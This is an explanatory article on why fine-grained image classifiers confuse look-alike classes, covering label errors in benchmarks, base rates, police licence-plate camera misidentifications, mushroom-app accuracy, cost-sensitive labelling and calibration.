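A test set usually comes from the same source as the training set. The makers of CUB, for example, collected photographs through web searches and then split them into training and test halves. To see how well networks trained on CUB classify photographs from elsewhere, Anderson and colleagues built a second test, iCub, with the same 200 species. For each species, they randomly picked 100 iNaturalist photographs whose labels the site's volunteers had agreed on. They then removed photographs of large flocks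 and mixed-species groups by hand, which left 16,876.

iCub was much harder for the networks than CUB. It had far fewer easy photographs and more elusive ones, and there was no species that all 30 networks identified correctly every time. One difference is that birds in iCub are often small or far away, and the networks got the small ones wrong more often. This fits the evidence on lost resolution.

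In an earlier study by the same group, *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020), networks that approached 90% accuracy on CUB fell to around 50% on a previous version of iCub with 19,698 photographs, so they made about five times as many errors. That version was unfiltered, and some of its pictures showed only a nest or eggs. The drop on clear photographs of birds would presumably be smaller, but nests and eggs probably don't account for most of it, because most of the photographs contained a recognisable bird of the right species.

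The researchers inspected the photographs that every network missed and sorted them into four groups:

- the species closely resembles another one
- the bird is off to one side, shares the picture with other animals or is absent
- the pose, age, sex or background is rare in the training photographs
- the picture is blurred or dark, or a branch hides the deciding detail

Only the first group consists of look-alike confusions in the strict sense. In the fourth, the species may be distinctive enough, but the photograph doesn't show the features that distinguish it.

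The 2020 study also reported 48.83% accuracy on the common tern in a cleaned version of CUB, where the five specialised methods averaged 90% to 91% overall. The species probably has about 28 test photographs, the average per species in that version, so its true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 30% to 67%. Even 67% is far below the overall score.

### When the label is wrong

Some apparent classifier mistakes are actually errors in the test's labels. Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, asked experts from the Cornell Lab of Ornithology to check all 11,788 photographs in CUB. The experts found 494 wrong labels, or 4.2% (the paper gives 4.4%). In 242 cases the bird belonged to another of CUB's 200 species, and in 252 it belonged to none of them.

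Of these errors, 262 are in the test half. Someone who identified every bird perfectly would disagree with 4.5% of the test labels and score about 95.5%, apart from any lucky matches. The purpose-built classifier's score of 93.1% on CUB is much closer to that limit than to 100%.

Paid online workers checked the labels in CUB. Van Horn and colleagues gave such workers quizzes on sparrows and shorebirds, with fewer than 40 possible answers each, and the most popular answer from ten workers was still wrong more than 30% of the time. A single answer from an experienced birdwatcher was more reliable than the ten workers' combined answer. Pooling answers removes careless slips but not mistakes that most people make, and most people can't tell one brown sparrow from another. Wrong labels are therefore likely to be most common among look-alikes.

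Anderson and colleagues used the experts' corrections to recheck the elusive photographs in CUB. In the test set, 72 of these photographs showed a species on CUB's list other than the one on the label. At least a third of the elusive photographs therefore had wrong labels, but the full share is unclear because the published counts for birds outside the list contradict each other. With the right label, all 30 networks were correct on 49 of the 72, and only eight remained elusive. These corrections alone reduced the elusive share from 3.8% to 2.7%. The researchers had no such corrections for cars or aircraft. If 1% of the Stanford Cars labels were wrong, they could account for about 80 of the 233 errors at the start of this section.

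Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, applied the same idea to ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, which researchers generally use as its test set. All 66 of the networks in one group missed the same 1,892 photographs. Two teams had already relabelled the collection, and according to the more recent labels, 61% of those photographs had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. The two shares are related by

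θ = πc / f

where θ is the share of wrong labels among the photographs that every network missed, π is the share of wrong labels overall, c is the share of wrongly labelled photographs that every network missed and f is the share of all photographs that every network missed. Here f is 3.8%, so c is about 21%. The same arithmetic for correctly labelled photographs gives less than 2%. A wrong label thus made a photograph roughly 12 times as likely to defeat all 66 networks.

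For 71% of the 1,892 images, at least one network correctly identified something in the picture. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that no network identified.

Building a difficult test from the photographs that current models get wrong can fill it with wrong labels. ImageNet-Hard was built this way, and Guo found that for 32% of the photographs it took from ImageNet, none of the answers the test accepts is correct. The problem is avoidable. ImageNet-A also began with photographs that a network had misclassified, but people then selected clear pictures of single objects. In a sample that one annotator checked, about 10% of its labels were wrong, no more than in ImageNet.

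### Better models or an unreliable ranking?

These findings could mean that models are better than their scores. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), five reviewers examined all 676 apparent mistakes that a large vision transformer made on part of ImageNet. In 298 cases, the reviewers decided the model was right, the answer was unclear or the original label was wrong. The model's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%.

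That review could only raise the score, because the reviewers didn't examine photographs on which the model agreed with the label, even if both were wrong. It also makes look-alikes seem a larger share of the remaining mistakes. Of the 378 real mistakes, 64% were confusions between similar classes. Another 14% involved an object from outside the list of classes that resembled one on it, such as a chinchilla that the model called a hamster. Vasudevan and colleagues judged that 41% of the 378 mistakes would be obviously wrong to a person who understood the classes.

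The other reading is that a flawed test can't rank the models. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular test sets of images, text and sound for wrong labels. Their software used the predictions of a trained network to estimate how many labels were wrong, then flagged that number of examples, starting with those with the lowest margin:

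margin = (probability of the given label) − (highest probability of any other label)

Five online workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of the flagged examples in the largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. At least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average by this measure, and 5.83% in ImageNet.

The true share of wrong labels among look-alikes is probably higher. A network that can barely separate two species gives them similar probabilities, and the software is unlikely to flag a photograph when the margin is so small. Even if it does, the decision is made by online workers, who did badly in the bird quizzes.

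Correcting the labelling errors didn't change how the models ranked on ImageNet. But Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks were more likely to reproduce the test's systematic labelling mistakes, presumably because they had learned similar mistakes from the training data. On the photographs whose labels had been corrected, larger networks did worse than smaller ones. The researchers calculated that if such photographs made up a further 6% of the test, the small ResNet-18 would beat the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels.

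In the most thorough check so far, *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and 3.8% of the photographs contained nothing from any ImageNet class. A third of the photographs showed objects from several classes, though the original test accepts only one answer for each photograph. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) classifies the omitted labels as missing rather than wrong. The new test accepts any correct label, so part of the improvement below comes from more lenient marking.

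The first two columns cover all photographs that contain an ImageNet class. The last column covers photographs that have one correct class and whose original label was wrong.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | New labels, original was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | 35.58% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.82% | 90.52% | 36.30% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | 36.74% |
| SigLIP2-g | 86.74% | 88.99% | 42.60% |
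| DINOv3 | 86.49% | 87.69% | 35.87% |
| SigLIP2 | 85.82% | 88.43% | 42.96% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | 46.11% |

The results support both readings. Every model scored higher with the new labels, GPT-5.4 by about five points. In the middle of the table, EfficientNetV2 fell from ahead of both SigLIP2 models to behind them. EVA-02 stayed in first place, but it gained almost nothing and had the lowest accuracy of all the models on the photographs in the last column. One would expect this if its high score came partly from learning ImageNet's labelling habits.

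Another possible explanation is that the annotators could see suggestions from models that match pictures with text, and later from vision-language models, while they worked. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions may have influenced the annotators' choices, which would favour GPT-5.4 and the SigLIP models.

Corrected labels seem unlikely to overturn a lead of several points between models of the same kind. Guo found that correcting the many wrong labels in ImageNet-Hard moved models in the top ten by no more than two places. Leads of a few tenths of a point are less secure. On CUB, a lead of 0.3 points is about 17 photographs, and 262 of the test labels are wrong.

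Relabelling is also least dependable for look-alikes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* relabels part of ImageNet but leaves out most of the closely related wildlife classes because they are so hard to annotate. Volkov and colleagues included them, but their seven annotators were not wildlife experts and relied on online references. One photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a rattlesnake that looks almost the same to a non-expert. The annotators identified it through a reverse image search that led to a wildlife biologist in Utah, but few photographs can be checked this way.

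### Rare classes and longer lists

When many classes are rare, overall accuracy can be far higher than the average accuracy across classes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an app recognises 1,000 kinds of card, and the 100 most common kinds make up 90% of the photographs. The app is right on 97% of the photographs of those 100 kinds and 60% of the photographs of the other 900. Its overall accuracy is then 93.3%, but its average across classes is 63.7%. A collector with an unusual card can expect accuracy closer to the second figure.

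The gap between the two averages has an exact meaning. If class k has n_k test photographs and accuracy a_k, then

overall accuracy − average across classes = covariance(n_k, a_k) / mean(n_k)

The covariance is positive when larger classes tend to have higher accuracy. This was true of all 16 networks that Hu and colleagues tested on Car-1000, and their overall scores were 1.7 to 2.6 points higher than their class averages.

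A gap of two points is small, but Car-1000 has only a mild imbalance between common and less common models. Hu and colleagues chose the 1,000 models for their popularity on a Chinese car website and tried to collect 500 pictures of each, so the dataset leaves out rare cars. The imbalance between common and rare species in nature is much greater, and Cui and colleagues reported poor accuracy on the rare species in iNaturalist.

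Accuracy tends to be lowest for rare classes, and their scores are also the least precise. Car-1000 reserves a fifth of each class's pictures for testing, an average of 28. A network that classified all 28 correctly could still have a true error rate of about 11%, and the possible error rate is even higher for classes with fewer pictures.

Car-1000 also suggests that error rates may rise as the list of classes grows. Its best network misclassified 10.6% of the test pictures, compared with 2.9% for the purpose-built classifier on the 196 classes of Stanford Cars. A shortage of examples can't explain the difference, because Car-1000 has about 84 training pictures per class and Stanford Cars has about 42. But the networks and the pictures also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a longer list.

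The number of classes probably matters less than how many of them look alike. Adding 100 trucks to the list would hardly affect a classifier's accuracy on a 2011 sedan, whereas adding the 2012 sedan could lower it considerably. Suppose a car has m look-alikes on the list, and each independently has a 2% chance of getting a higher logit than the right class. The classifier is then right with probability

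0.98^m

If a classifier has an independent 2% chance of confusing an object with each of its look-alikes, its accuracy is 98% with one look-alike, 90% with five and 82% with ten. Car-1000 has 154 classes of compact SUV alone. A score on a short list of classes can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy on a full catalogue, where every model year and every printing has its own entry.

The photographs in Car-1000 may also be easier to recognise than those a user would take. Hu and colleagues started with 394,871 different pictures from the web, and their three annotators kept 140,267. Many of the others must have shown the wrong car or no car at all, but some may have been rejected because they were hard to recognise.

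### How base rates change the meaning of a label

Most fine-grained test sets contain similar numbers of photographs for each class, but people usually photograph some classes more often than others. This imbalance affects how far a user can trust a label.

Take the two printings of a trading card again. Suppose a classifier is right on 98% of the photographs of each printing, and a dealer photographs 10,000 cards. One card in 200 is rare, so the dealer has 50 rare cards and 9,950 common ones. The classifier makes one mistake on the rare cards and 199 on the common ones:

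| True printing | Labelled common | Labelled rare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,751 | 199 | 9,950 |
| Rare | 1 | 49 | 50 |

The classifier labels 248 cards "rare", but only 49 of them are. The "rare" label is right about 20% of the time, even though the classifier is 98% accurate on both printings. The "common" label is right 99.99% of the time.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. If r is the base rate of the rare printing, s is the classifier's accuracy on rare cards and t is its accuracy on common cards, then

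reliability of the label "rare" = rs / [rs + (1 − r)(1 − t)]

The table below keeps both accuracies at 98% and changes only the base rate.

| Share of cards that are rare | Reliability of the label "rare" |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% |
| 1 in 50 | 50% |
| 1 in 200 | 20% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |

A test with equal numbers of both printings corresponds to the first row. The dealer is in the fourth, with the same classifier.

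Raising s, the share of rare cards the classifier recognises, barely helps. Even if it recognised all of them, the label "rare" would be right only about 20% of the time, because nearly all the false alarms come from common cards. Raising t, the share of common cards it doesn't mistake for rare ones, helps much more. For the label to be right 90% of the time, the classifier could mistake only about one common card in 1,800 for a rare one, so t would have to be about 99.94%.

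A developer can reduce the false alarms by building the base rate into the classifier's logits, as in the example of the worn cards. However, the classifier then misses more of the rare cards whose marks are faint or worn.

Checking that a classifier meets the stricter standard would also take a much larger test. By the rule of three, the classifier would have to label about 5,500 common cards without a mistake, which is more than 130 times the number of photographs Stanford Cars has for the average class.

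## How does a wrong label become a costly mistake?

A wrong label causes harm only when someone acts on it. For example, a card dealer loses money when someone sells a $2,000 card for $20 because a program labelled it "common". Costly mistakes usually happen when a classifier makes a wrong prediction, a rule determines what to do about it, a person acts without checking, and the action is hard to undo. The disputed rental-car charges followed this pattern, with a scanner's finding leading to a bill.

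Police number-plate cameras provide the best public record of each step from wrong label to mistake, because a wrongful stop often produces body-camera footage, police reports and a lawsuit. The cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads each plate and compares it with a hot list, a database of plates that police are looking for. If a plate matches, the system alerts officers. Some systems also let officers search the stored photographs by make, model and colour. Most of the cases below involve cameras from Flock Safety, a US company.

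### A 7 read as a 2

Reading a number plate is a form of fine-grained classification. The software sorts each character into one of 36 classes, some of which look alike, such as 0 and O. Small error rates also add up over a whole plate. If the software reads each of seven characters correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it reads the whole plate correctly about 93% of the time (0.99^7).

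In April 2024, software for a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread a 7 on the plate of a red Dodge pickup as a 2 and alerted an officer that the plate was stolen, according to Business Insider's *A $7.5 billion cop-tech darling runs headfirst into human consequences*. Atlanta Black Star's *‘What Is All You Doing, Man?’* reports that the plate on the hot list belonged to a tan Chevrolet Malibu. Anyone who compared the pickup with a description of a tan sedan could have dismissed the alert.

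Officers drew their guns and ordered the driver out, and one released a police dog, which bit him. The driver went to hospital and then to jail on charges of resisting arrest and obstructing official business. WTOL, a local television station, reports that the police department found that using the dog was within its policy. The department reprimanded the officer for failing to compare the plate with the alert by eye.

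According to the driver's lawsuit, the officer read the real plate number to a dispatcher while already pointing a gun at the truck, but carried on because of how the driver was behaving. Prosecutors' charges were dismissed four months later, and the driver has since agreed to a settlement.

Police in Roseville, California, received far more misreads but say they stopped nobody because of them. They reviewed 1,427 alerts for stolen cars and cars linked to felonies and found that 1,011 (71%) were misreads and 416 were correct. Under the department's rules, a dispatcher compares the photograph with the hot list and asks the agency that listed the plate whether it is still wanted. An officer must then confirm the plate by eye before making a stop. Comparing the photograph with the hot list would have caught the Toledo error.

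The error rate among all plates can be low even when 71% of alerts are wrong, for the same reason that most cards labelled "rare" can be common. Suppose the Roseville cameras read 10 million plates in the period (an invented number) and got 7% of them wrong, which would be 700,000 misreads. Most misreads produce a number that isn't on the hot list, so nobody sees them. If only about one misread in 690 matched a wanted plate, that would be enough to produce the 1,011 false alerts.

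As with the cards, the share of false alerts also depends on the base rate, which here is the number of wanted cars that drive past. A single car can also raise that share if its plate is misread repeatedly. Carscoops' *This City’s AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong 7 Out Of 10* describes an innocent driver whose plate kept setting off alerts because the software confused a 9 with an 8.

Flock has claimed accuracy rates from 93% to 99%, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*. The company says Roseville is an unusual case because the hardware was older and the city asked for cameras that see only the backs of cars, placed higher and further away than Flock recommends. Distance reduces resolution, so the placement is a plausible reason for more misreads. Jalopnik asks why Flock, which maintains its own cameras, didn't replace the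 older ones.

Outsiders have had little chance to test Flock's accuracy claims. IPVM, a publication that covers security products, quotes a 2024 complaint by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that the company refuses to allow independent review.

### The right kind of car but the wrong car

In other cases the software made no visible mistake. On 26 November 2025, San Diego police were looking for a red Alfa Romeo after an attempted carjacking. They had chased the car but lost it without getting a clear look at its plate. A Flock camera had photographed a red Alfa Romeo in another part of the city, and a detective decided it was the same car because of its red paint and black tinted windows. Police arrested the three men who had been in it.

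They had identified a car of the right class, but it wasn't the suspect's. Times of San Diego reports that the camera photographed it five miles away, 23 seconds after officers had first tried to stop the suspect. A car would have had to average about 780 miles per hour to be in both places. The photograph came with its time and location, so a simple check would have ruled the car out without any improvement in image classification.

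Two further checks failed. Police took the carjacking victim to look at the men they had detained, and the victim identified one of the passengers, citing his jacket, beard and skin colour. The victim had earlier described a grey hooded top, but the passenger's was white. A search of the car found no weapons, but the passenger still spent nearly a month in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. The city rejected claims from him and the driver for $1.5 million each in damages, and their lawyer says they will sue.

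A Florida woman spent 13 days in jail because of a similar match. According to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*, police investigating a fatal hit-and-run searched Flock's system for a black Dodge Durango, and she drove one.

Accounts of a third case, in Lexington, Kentucky, differ over whether software or officers made the match. In September 2026, armed police investigating a road-rage assault surrounded a couple's home at four in the morning. Hogsten (2026), in *Lexington couple questions Flock cameras after lead mismatches their car*, writes that a Flock camera image matched the couple's truck to the investigation, which could suggest that the software identified the truck.

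Wilkins (2026) reports in *Innocent Couple Confused When Armed Cops Surround Their Home* that the victim hadn't seen the plate well but was fairly confident of the make, model and colour. Police entered those details into Flock's search and identified the couple's truck as a possible match. They were looking for a dark Ram 2500, according to Hughes (2026) in *Flock Cameras Lead Police To Identify Wrong Car In Road Rage Case*. At the door, an officer told the couple that the wanted truck was "nearly identical" to theirs.

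On this evidence, the software found a truck that fitted the description, and officers decided that this lead justified an armed visit. Nobody reports a misread plate, and the truck's label seems to have been correct. Jalopnik lists Kentucky among six states whose laws require police to verify plate-reader data before a traffic stop. But comparing plates couldn't have cleared this couple, because the police had no plate number to compare with theirs.

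Lexington police had followed the same steps in 2023. According to their statement in LexingtonKY.news' *Flock cameras lead to wrongful murder arrest in Lexington* (2023), they used a description to find a matching vehicle near a shooting, took its plate number from the photograph and looked up the registered owner. The plate number made the lead look specific, but the only evidence behind it was a description.

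The weakness of such a match is easy to calculate. If N vehicles fit the description, the wanted one is among them and police know nothing else, each has a probability of

p = 1/N

If there are 150 dark Ram 2500s in the area, each has about a 0.7% chance of being the truck police are looking for. If only five of them passed near the scene within the hour, the chance rises to 20% for each of those five. A perfect classifier wouldn't change these figures, because all the trucks belong to the class. To do better, police need evidence about the individual vehicle, such as its plate, a dent or where it was at the time.

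### A correct reading of a wrong list

In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, boxed in a Range Rover outside a department store. The driver was a motoring journalist who had borrowed the car from the manufacturer to review it. In *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*, Feder describes how the error happened.

The Range Rover's New Jersey plate read 34 10 DTM, with the 10 in much smaller type. The manufacturer had lost a different plate, 34 03 DTM, during a photo shoot in Los Angeles and reported the loss to the police. That plate went into the records as 34 DTM, without the small digits. According to Feder, Flock's software also skipped the small digits when it read the Range Rover's plate, so the two incomplete numbers matched.

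This case differs from the Toledo misread because the listed plate was already wrong. Plymouth police told FOX 9 (*Flock camera error leads to Minnesota car reviewer being swarmed by cops*) that the number was incomplete in the national crime database. They said an officer who checked the plate by hand would have received the same information. But the camera software also seems to have contributed, because if it had read all seven characters, they wouldn't have exactly matched the five on the list.

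Comparing the car with the alert might not have cleared it, because the five large characters did match, and an officer who didn't know about New Jersey's small digits might well have accepted the plate. The error also affected other cars, since every plate of the form 34 ## DTM now matched the same entry. An officer told Feder that the cameras were tracking four other such cars in Minnesota that week. In Nebraska, another journalist in a borrowed Range Rover spent 90 minutes at the roadside on a 98-degree afternoon, as he recounts in Pickup Truck Talk's *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop* (2026). The police database couldn't verify the car's identification number.

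Lists of stolen vehicles also go out of date. *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, 2026) examined two months of alerts from cameras inside police cars. For 161 alerts, officers confirmed that the software had read the plate correctly but found that the vehicle wasn't stolen. Another 337 alerts led to the recovery of stolen vehicles. About a third of these 498 alerts were therefore false, even though the software had read every plate correctly.

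Police had often already recovered the car, but nobody had removed its plate from the list, so the alert led officers to the lawful owner. 404 Media describes the 161 as innocent people whom police pulled over, but the review is worded more cautiously, and some of the cars may have been parked. The police department let its Flock contract expire soon after the review, although these results came from another company's cameras, made by Axon.

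### How common are these cases?

The longest published list of cases comes from the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026). The institute, a US legal organisation, searched news reports and court records and initially found 27 cases since 2018. In nearly two-thirds of them, officers pointed guns at innocent people before realising the mistake. Machine errors caused about a third of the cases. In the rest, officers entered wrong information or misinterpreted what the system showed.

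The institute represents residents who are suing San Jose and Norfolk over their camera networks, so it has an interest in the result. Its classification isn't always reliable either. In its updated list of 37 entries, it attributes the Lexington mistake to the camera, which doesn't fit Wilkins's account. It also includes Roseville's 71%, which is a statistic and not a wrongful stop.

The list is also incomplete, as the institute acknowledges. It leaves out the 2023 murder arrest in Lexington, and a stop in Leitchfield, Kentucky, that K105's *Leitchfield PD releases bodycam footage & statement* attributes to a misread plate. It excludes cameras mounted on police cars, so none of the Los Angeles alerts count. Cases reach the list only if someone reports them or sues, and people are more likely to do so when police draw their guns, so the two-thirds figure is probably too high for wrongful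 stops in general.

The institute found only one place that regularly published its errors, Oak Park, Illinois. In a typical reporting period there, at least a third of the stops that followed a Flock alert ended with police releasing the driver because of a data problem.

Some critics count misread plates, which overstates the danger because most misreads match nothing on a hot list. Flock says its cameras see 20 billion vehicles a month and accurately capture 93% of plates, and the institute concludes that well over a billion readings a month must be inaccurate. That figure may include plates that the software couldn't read at all. The number of false alerts that officers act on would be much more informative, but few police departments publish it.

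### Cards and coins

Well-documented cases in which a classifier's mistake caused a loss on a collectible are hard to find, perhaps more because people don't notice these losses than because they are rare. A buyer who pays $2,000 for a common card labelled "rare" will probably find out and complain. But a seller who lets a rare printing go for $20 may never learn of the mistake, and the person who bought it has no reason to mention it. Complaints will therefore tend to be about common cards labelled "rare", even if the opposite error costs more.

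Most of the large losses on record involve deliberate deception. Business Insider's *Inside the fraud scandal that's rocked the $15 billion trading card industry* (2026) reports on Anthony Curcio, who appeared in federal court in January 2026 facing prison, and on a $168,000 Michael Jordan rookie card. Federal prosecutors charged Curcio and another man in 2024 with selling cards under false high grades, in a scheme they said involved more than $2 million in sales and attempted sales.

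This kind of fraud can happen without an image classifier making a mistake. A program could correctly identify the player, the set and the year while the grade printed on the plastic case is forged. A program that read the case would repeat the forged grade. The steps that follow are the same as when a classifier gives a wrong label, though. Buyers follow a rule that a higher grade justifies a higher price, and they have good reason not to check the card itself, because opening a genuine case would destroy the proof of its grade.

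Swapped items are another problem that a class label can't solve. A buyer could receive a well-preserved coin and return a worn one of the same type and year, or send back a different copy of the same card. A classifier would correctly give both items the same label. The seller would need instance identification, which uses photographs of scratches or printing flaws to recognize a particular item.

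### Mushrooms

If a classifier labels a death cap (*Amanita phalloides*) as an edible mushroom, someone may eat it, and the poison can destroy their liver. Victims usually feel well for at least six hours after eating it, so by the time they learn that the label was wrong, they have absorbed the poison.

*A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs* (Hodgson, McKenzie and colleagues, 2023) tested three phone apps on pictures of 78 specimens. A poisons information centre in Victoria, Australia, had received the pictures in 2020 and 2021, and an expert had identified the mushrooms. The table shows how often each app gave the right species.

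| App | All specimens | Poisonous specimens | Death caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture Mushroom | 49% | 44% | 60% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 35% | 30% | 67% |
| iNaturalist | 35% | 40% | 27% |

The app that was most accurate overall was not the best at identifying death caps, so overall accuracy would have been a poor basis for choosing the safest one. The last column would fit a sample of only about 15 death caps, so the differences between apps are imprecise. Developers have also had several years to improve the apps. A wrong answer isn't always dangerous, because an app that mistakes a death cap for another deadly species still gives the user a reason not to eat it.

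None of the mushroom identification apps came close to being reliable enough for deciding whether a mushroom is safe to eat. In 2022, an Ohio man became seriously ill after eating poisonous mushrooms that a phone app had identified as edible.

### Choosing a label by its cost

A classifier normally chooses the most probable class, which is the best policy if every mistake costs the same. When the costs differ, choosing the label with the lowest expected cost is better. This requires a cost matrix, a table laid out like a confusion matrix but with the cost of each outcome in place of a count.

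If the classifier labels a rare card "common", the dealer sells a $2,000 card for $20 and loses $1,980. Suppose that when it labels a common card "rare", the dealer pays a grading company $60 to examine the card and learns that it is common.

| True printing | Labelled common | Labelled rare |
|---|---|---|
| Common | $0 | $60 |
| Rare | $1,980 | $0 |

If p_i is the probability of class i, and C_ij is the cost of giving label j to an object of class i, then

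expected cost of label j = p_1 C_1j + p_2 C_2j + … + p_K C_Kj

If a card has a 10% chance of being rare, labeling it "common" has an expected cost of 0.1 × $1,980, or $198, and labeling it "rare" has an expected cost of 0.9 × $60, or $54. The dealer should treat the card as rare, although it is probably common.

The two labels have equal expected costs when p × $1,980 = (1 − p) × $60, so the threshold is

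p = 60 / (60 + 1,980) = 2.9%

If a card has more than about a 3% chance of being rare, labelling it "rare" costs less on average than labelling it "common". The classifier whose "rare" label was right only 20% of the time can therefore still save the dealer money. Among 10,000 cards, it labelled 199 common ones "rare", at a cost of $11,940, and missed one rare card, at a cost of $1,980, for a total of $13,920. Labelling every card "common" would be more accurate, at 99.5% instead of 98%, but would cost the dealer $99,000.

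The cost matrix also gives worn cards more protection. The threshold on the logit gap moves from zero to log(60/1,980), or about −3.5. In the earlier example, the label changed to "common" once the mark had lost about a third of its evidence. With the new threshold, the mark can lose about 78% before the label changes. If the mark has vanished, the probability falls to about the base rate of 0.5%, and "common" is again the cheaper label.

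This assumes that the probabilities are accurate. If a classifier gives a 1% probability of being rare to cards that are rare 5% of the time, it will put them below the threshold, and the dealer will lose money on them.

For an arrest, by contrast, a false match is worse than a missed one. Missing the right car may mean that police find it a day later, while acting on the wrong one can injure or jail an innocent person. The threshold therefore depends on the action as well as the label. The next table uses invented ratios to show how quickly the threshold rises.

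| Act | Cost if it is the wrong car, relative to missing the right one | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the plate by eye | 1/100 | 1% |
| Ordinary traffic stop | 1/2 | 33% |
| Stop at gunpoint | 10 | 91% |
| A month in jail | 100 | 99% |

Roseville's alerts were right 29% of the time. Given these ratios, such an alert is reason enough to look at a plate but not to stop the car. This supports Flock's statement to FOX 9 that police should treat alerts as leads and verify them independently. But that advice isn't enough on its own, because sending an urgent "stolen car" alert to an armed officer makes the more harmful responses more likely.

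Mushroom identification is one of the few fields where a standard test penalizes some mistakes more than others. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition to identify fungi from photographs. One of its scores adds 100 penalty points for labelling a poisonous species as an edible one and one point for the reverse. Confusing two edible species, or two poisonous ones, adds no points to that score. With these penalties, a program should choose an edible label only if the probability that the mushroom is poisonous is below 1/101, or about 1%.

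A hundredfold penalty can improve a ranking of classifiers, but it is still far too lenient for someone deciding what to eat. Suppose a meal is worth $10, a life is worth $10 million, and a poisonous mushroom of this kind kills one in ten people who eat it. The expected cost of eating a poisonous one is then $1 million, so the meal is worth the risk only if the chance that the mushroom is poisonous is below about one in 100,000. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 300,000 photographs that the app labelled "edible", with no poisonous mushrooms among them, to show that it meets this standard.

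### Similar classes can have very different costs

Another line of research measures how bad a mistake is by how far apart the predicted and correct classes are in a hierarchy. For example, model years might branch off from models, models from types of vehicle, and vehicles from objects in general. The severity of a mistake is the number of levels from the two classes up to their nearest shared branch. Confusing a 2011 sedan with the 2012 version has a severity of one, while confusing it with a sparrow is much more severe.

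Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues found in *Making Better Mistakes* (2020) that networks had become much more accurate on ImageNet over the years, but the average severity of their remaining mistakes had hardly changed. They tried two ways of training networks to make milder mistakes. One, called soft labels, trains the network to give some probability to classes near the true one. Both methods made mistakes less severe but also lowered overall accuracy somewhat.

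That trade is a poor one for look-alikes, because soft labels narrow the gap between their logits, just as wrong training labels do.

In *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes in Deep Networks*, Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) found that some methods had lowered the average severity of their mistakes mainly by adding mild ones. Suppose a classifier makes 50 mistakes of severity one and 50 of severity five, an average of three. If it makes another 50 mistakes of severity one, the average falls to 2.3, although the classifier is wrong more often and makes just as many severe mistakes.

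Their own method leaves the trained network alone. It takes the network's probabilities and chooses the label with the lowest expected cost, as the card dealer does, but uses distances in the tree as the costs. This can help when the network is torn between a sedan and a sparrow. It can't help with two classes on the same branch. Write p_a and p_b for their probabilities. Both classes are equally far from every other class, so those terms cancel, and

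expected cost of a − expected cost of b = (p_b − p_a) × (distance between a and b)

The cheaper label is always the more probable one, and the threshold between two look-alikes returns to 50%, compared with 3% for the dealer's two printings.

The underlying difficulty is that a tree records how classes are related, and people pay for what they do with the label. Some confusions between mushrooms show how far the two can diverge:

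| True species | Label | Relationship | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | Destroying angel | Same genus | None, since both are deadly |
| Death cap | Caesar's mushroom | Same genus | Possible death, since Caesar's mushroom is edible |
| Chanterelle | Porcini | Different orders | A different dinner, since both are edible |

The first two mistakes have the same severity in the tree, and the third is more severe. This scale doesn't capture the San Diego arrests, because both cars belonged to the class "red Alfa Romeo". A hierarchy may be a reasonable substitute for the matrix when nobody knows how people will use a classifier, but a card dealer or a police department knows how it will use one and can put its own costs in the matrix.

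## How can a likely confusion be caught before anyone acts on it?

A cost matrix reliably identifies the label with the lower expected cost only if the classifier's probabilities are accurate. A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated classifier labels 1,000 photographs with 80% confidence each, about 800 of those labels are correct.

To measure calibration, researchers sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence, such as 80% to 87%, and compare each bin's confidence with its accuracy:

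calibration error = sum over bins of (share of photographs in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports calibration errors of 4% to 10% for most of the networks it tested. ResNet-50's error was 9.19% on 200 bird species and 4.3% on Stanford Cars.

The paper recommends temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number T before the softmax step:

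p_i = exp(o_i / T) / [exp(o_1 / T) + exp(o_2 / T) + … + exp(o_K / T)]

Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores, called logits, by a number T. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest loss on photographs they kept out of training. A T above 1 lowers the classifier's confidence. For example, if the logits for two sedans differ by 3, the classifier is 95% confident in the higher-scoring one. A T of 2 reduces the difference to 1.5 and the confidence to 82%. Temperature scaling cut the calibration error to 1.85% on bird photographs and 2.35% on car photographs.

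Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by the same positive number, doesn't correct any wrong labels, because the largest logit stays the largest. When two look-alike classes are far ahead of the rest, it also doesn't change which photographs have the lowest confidence. The model's confidence becomes more accurate, but no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

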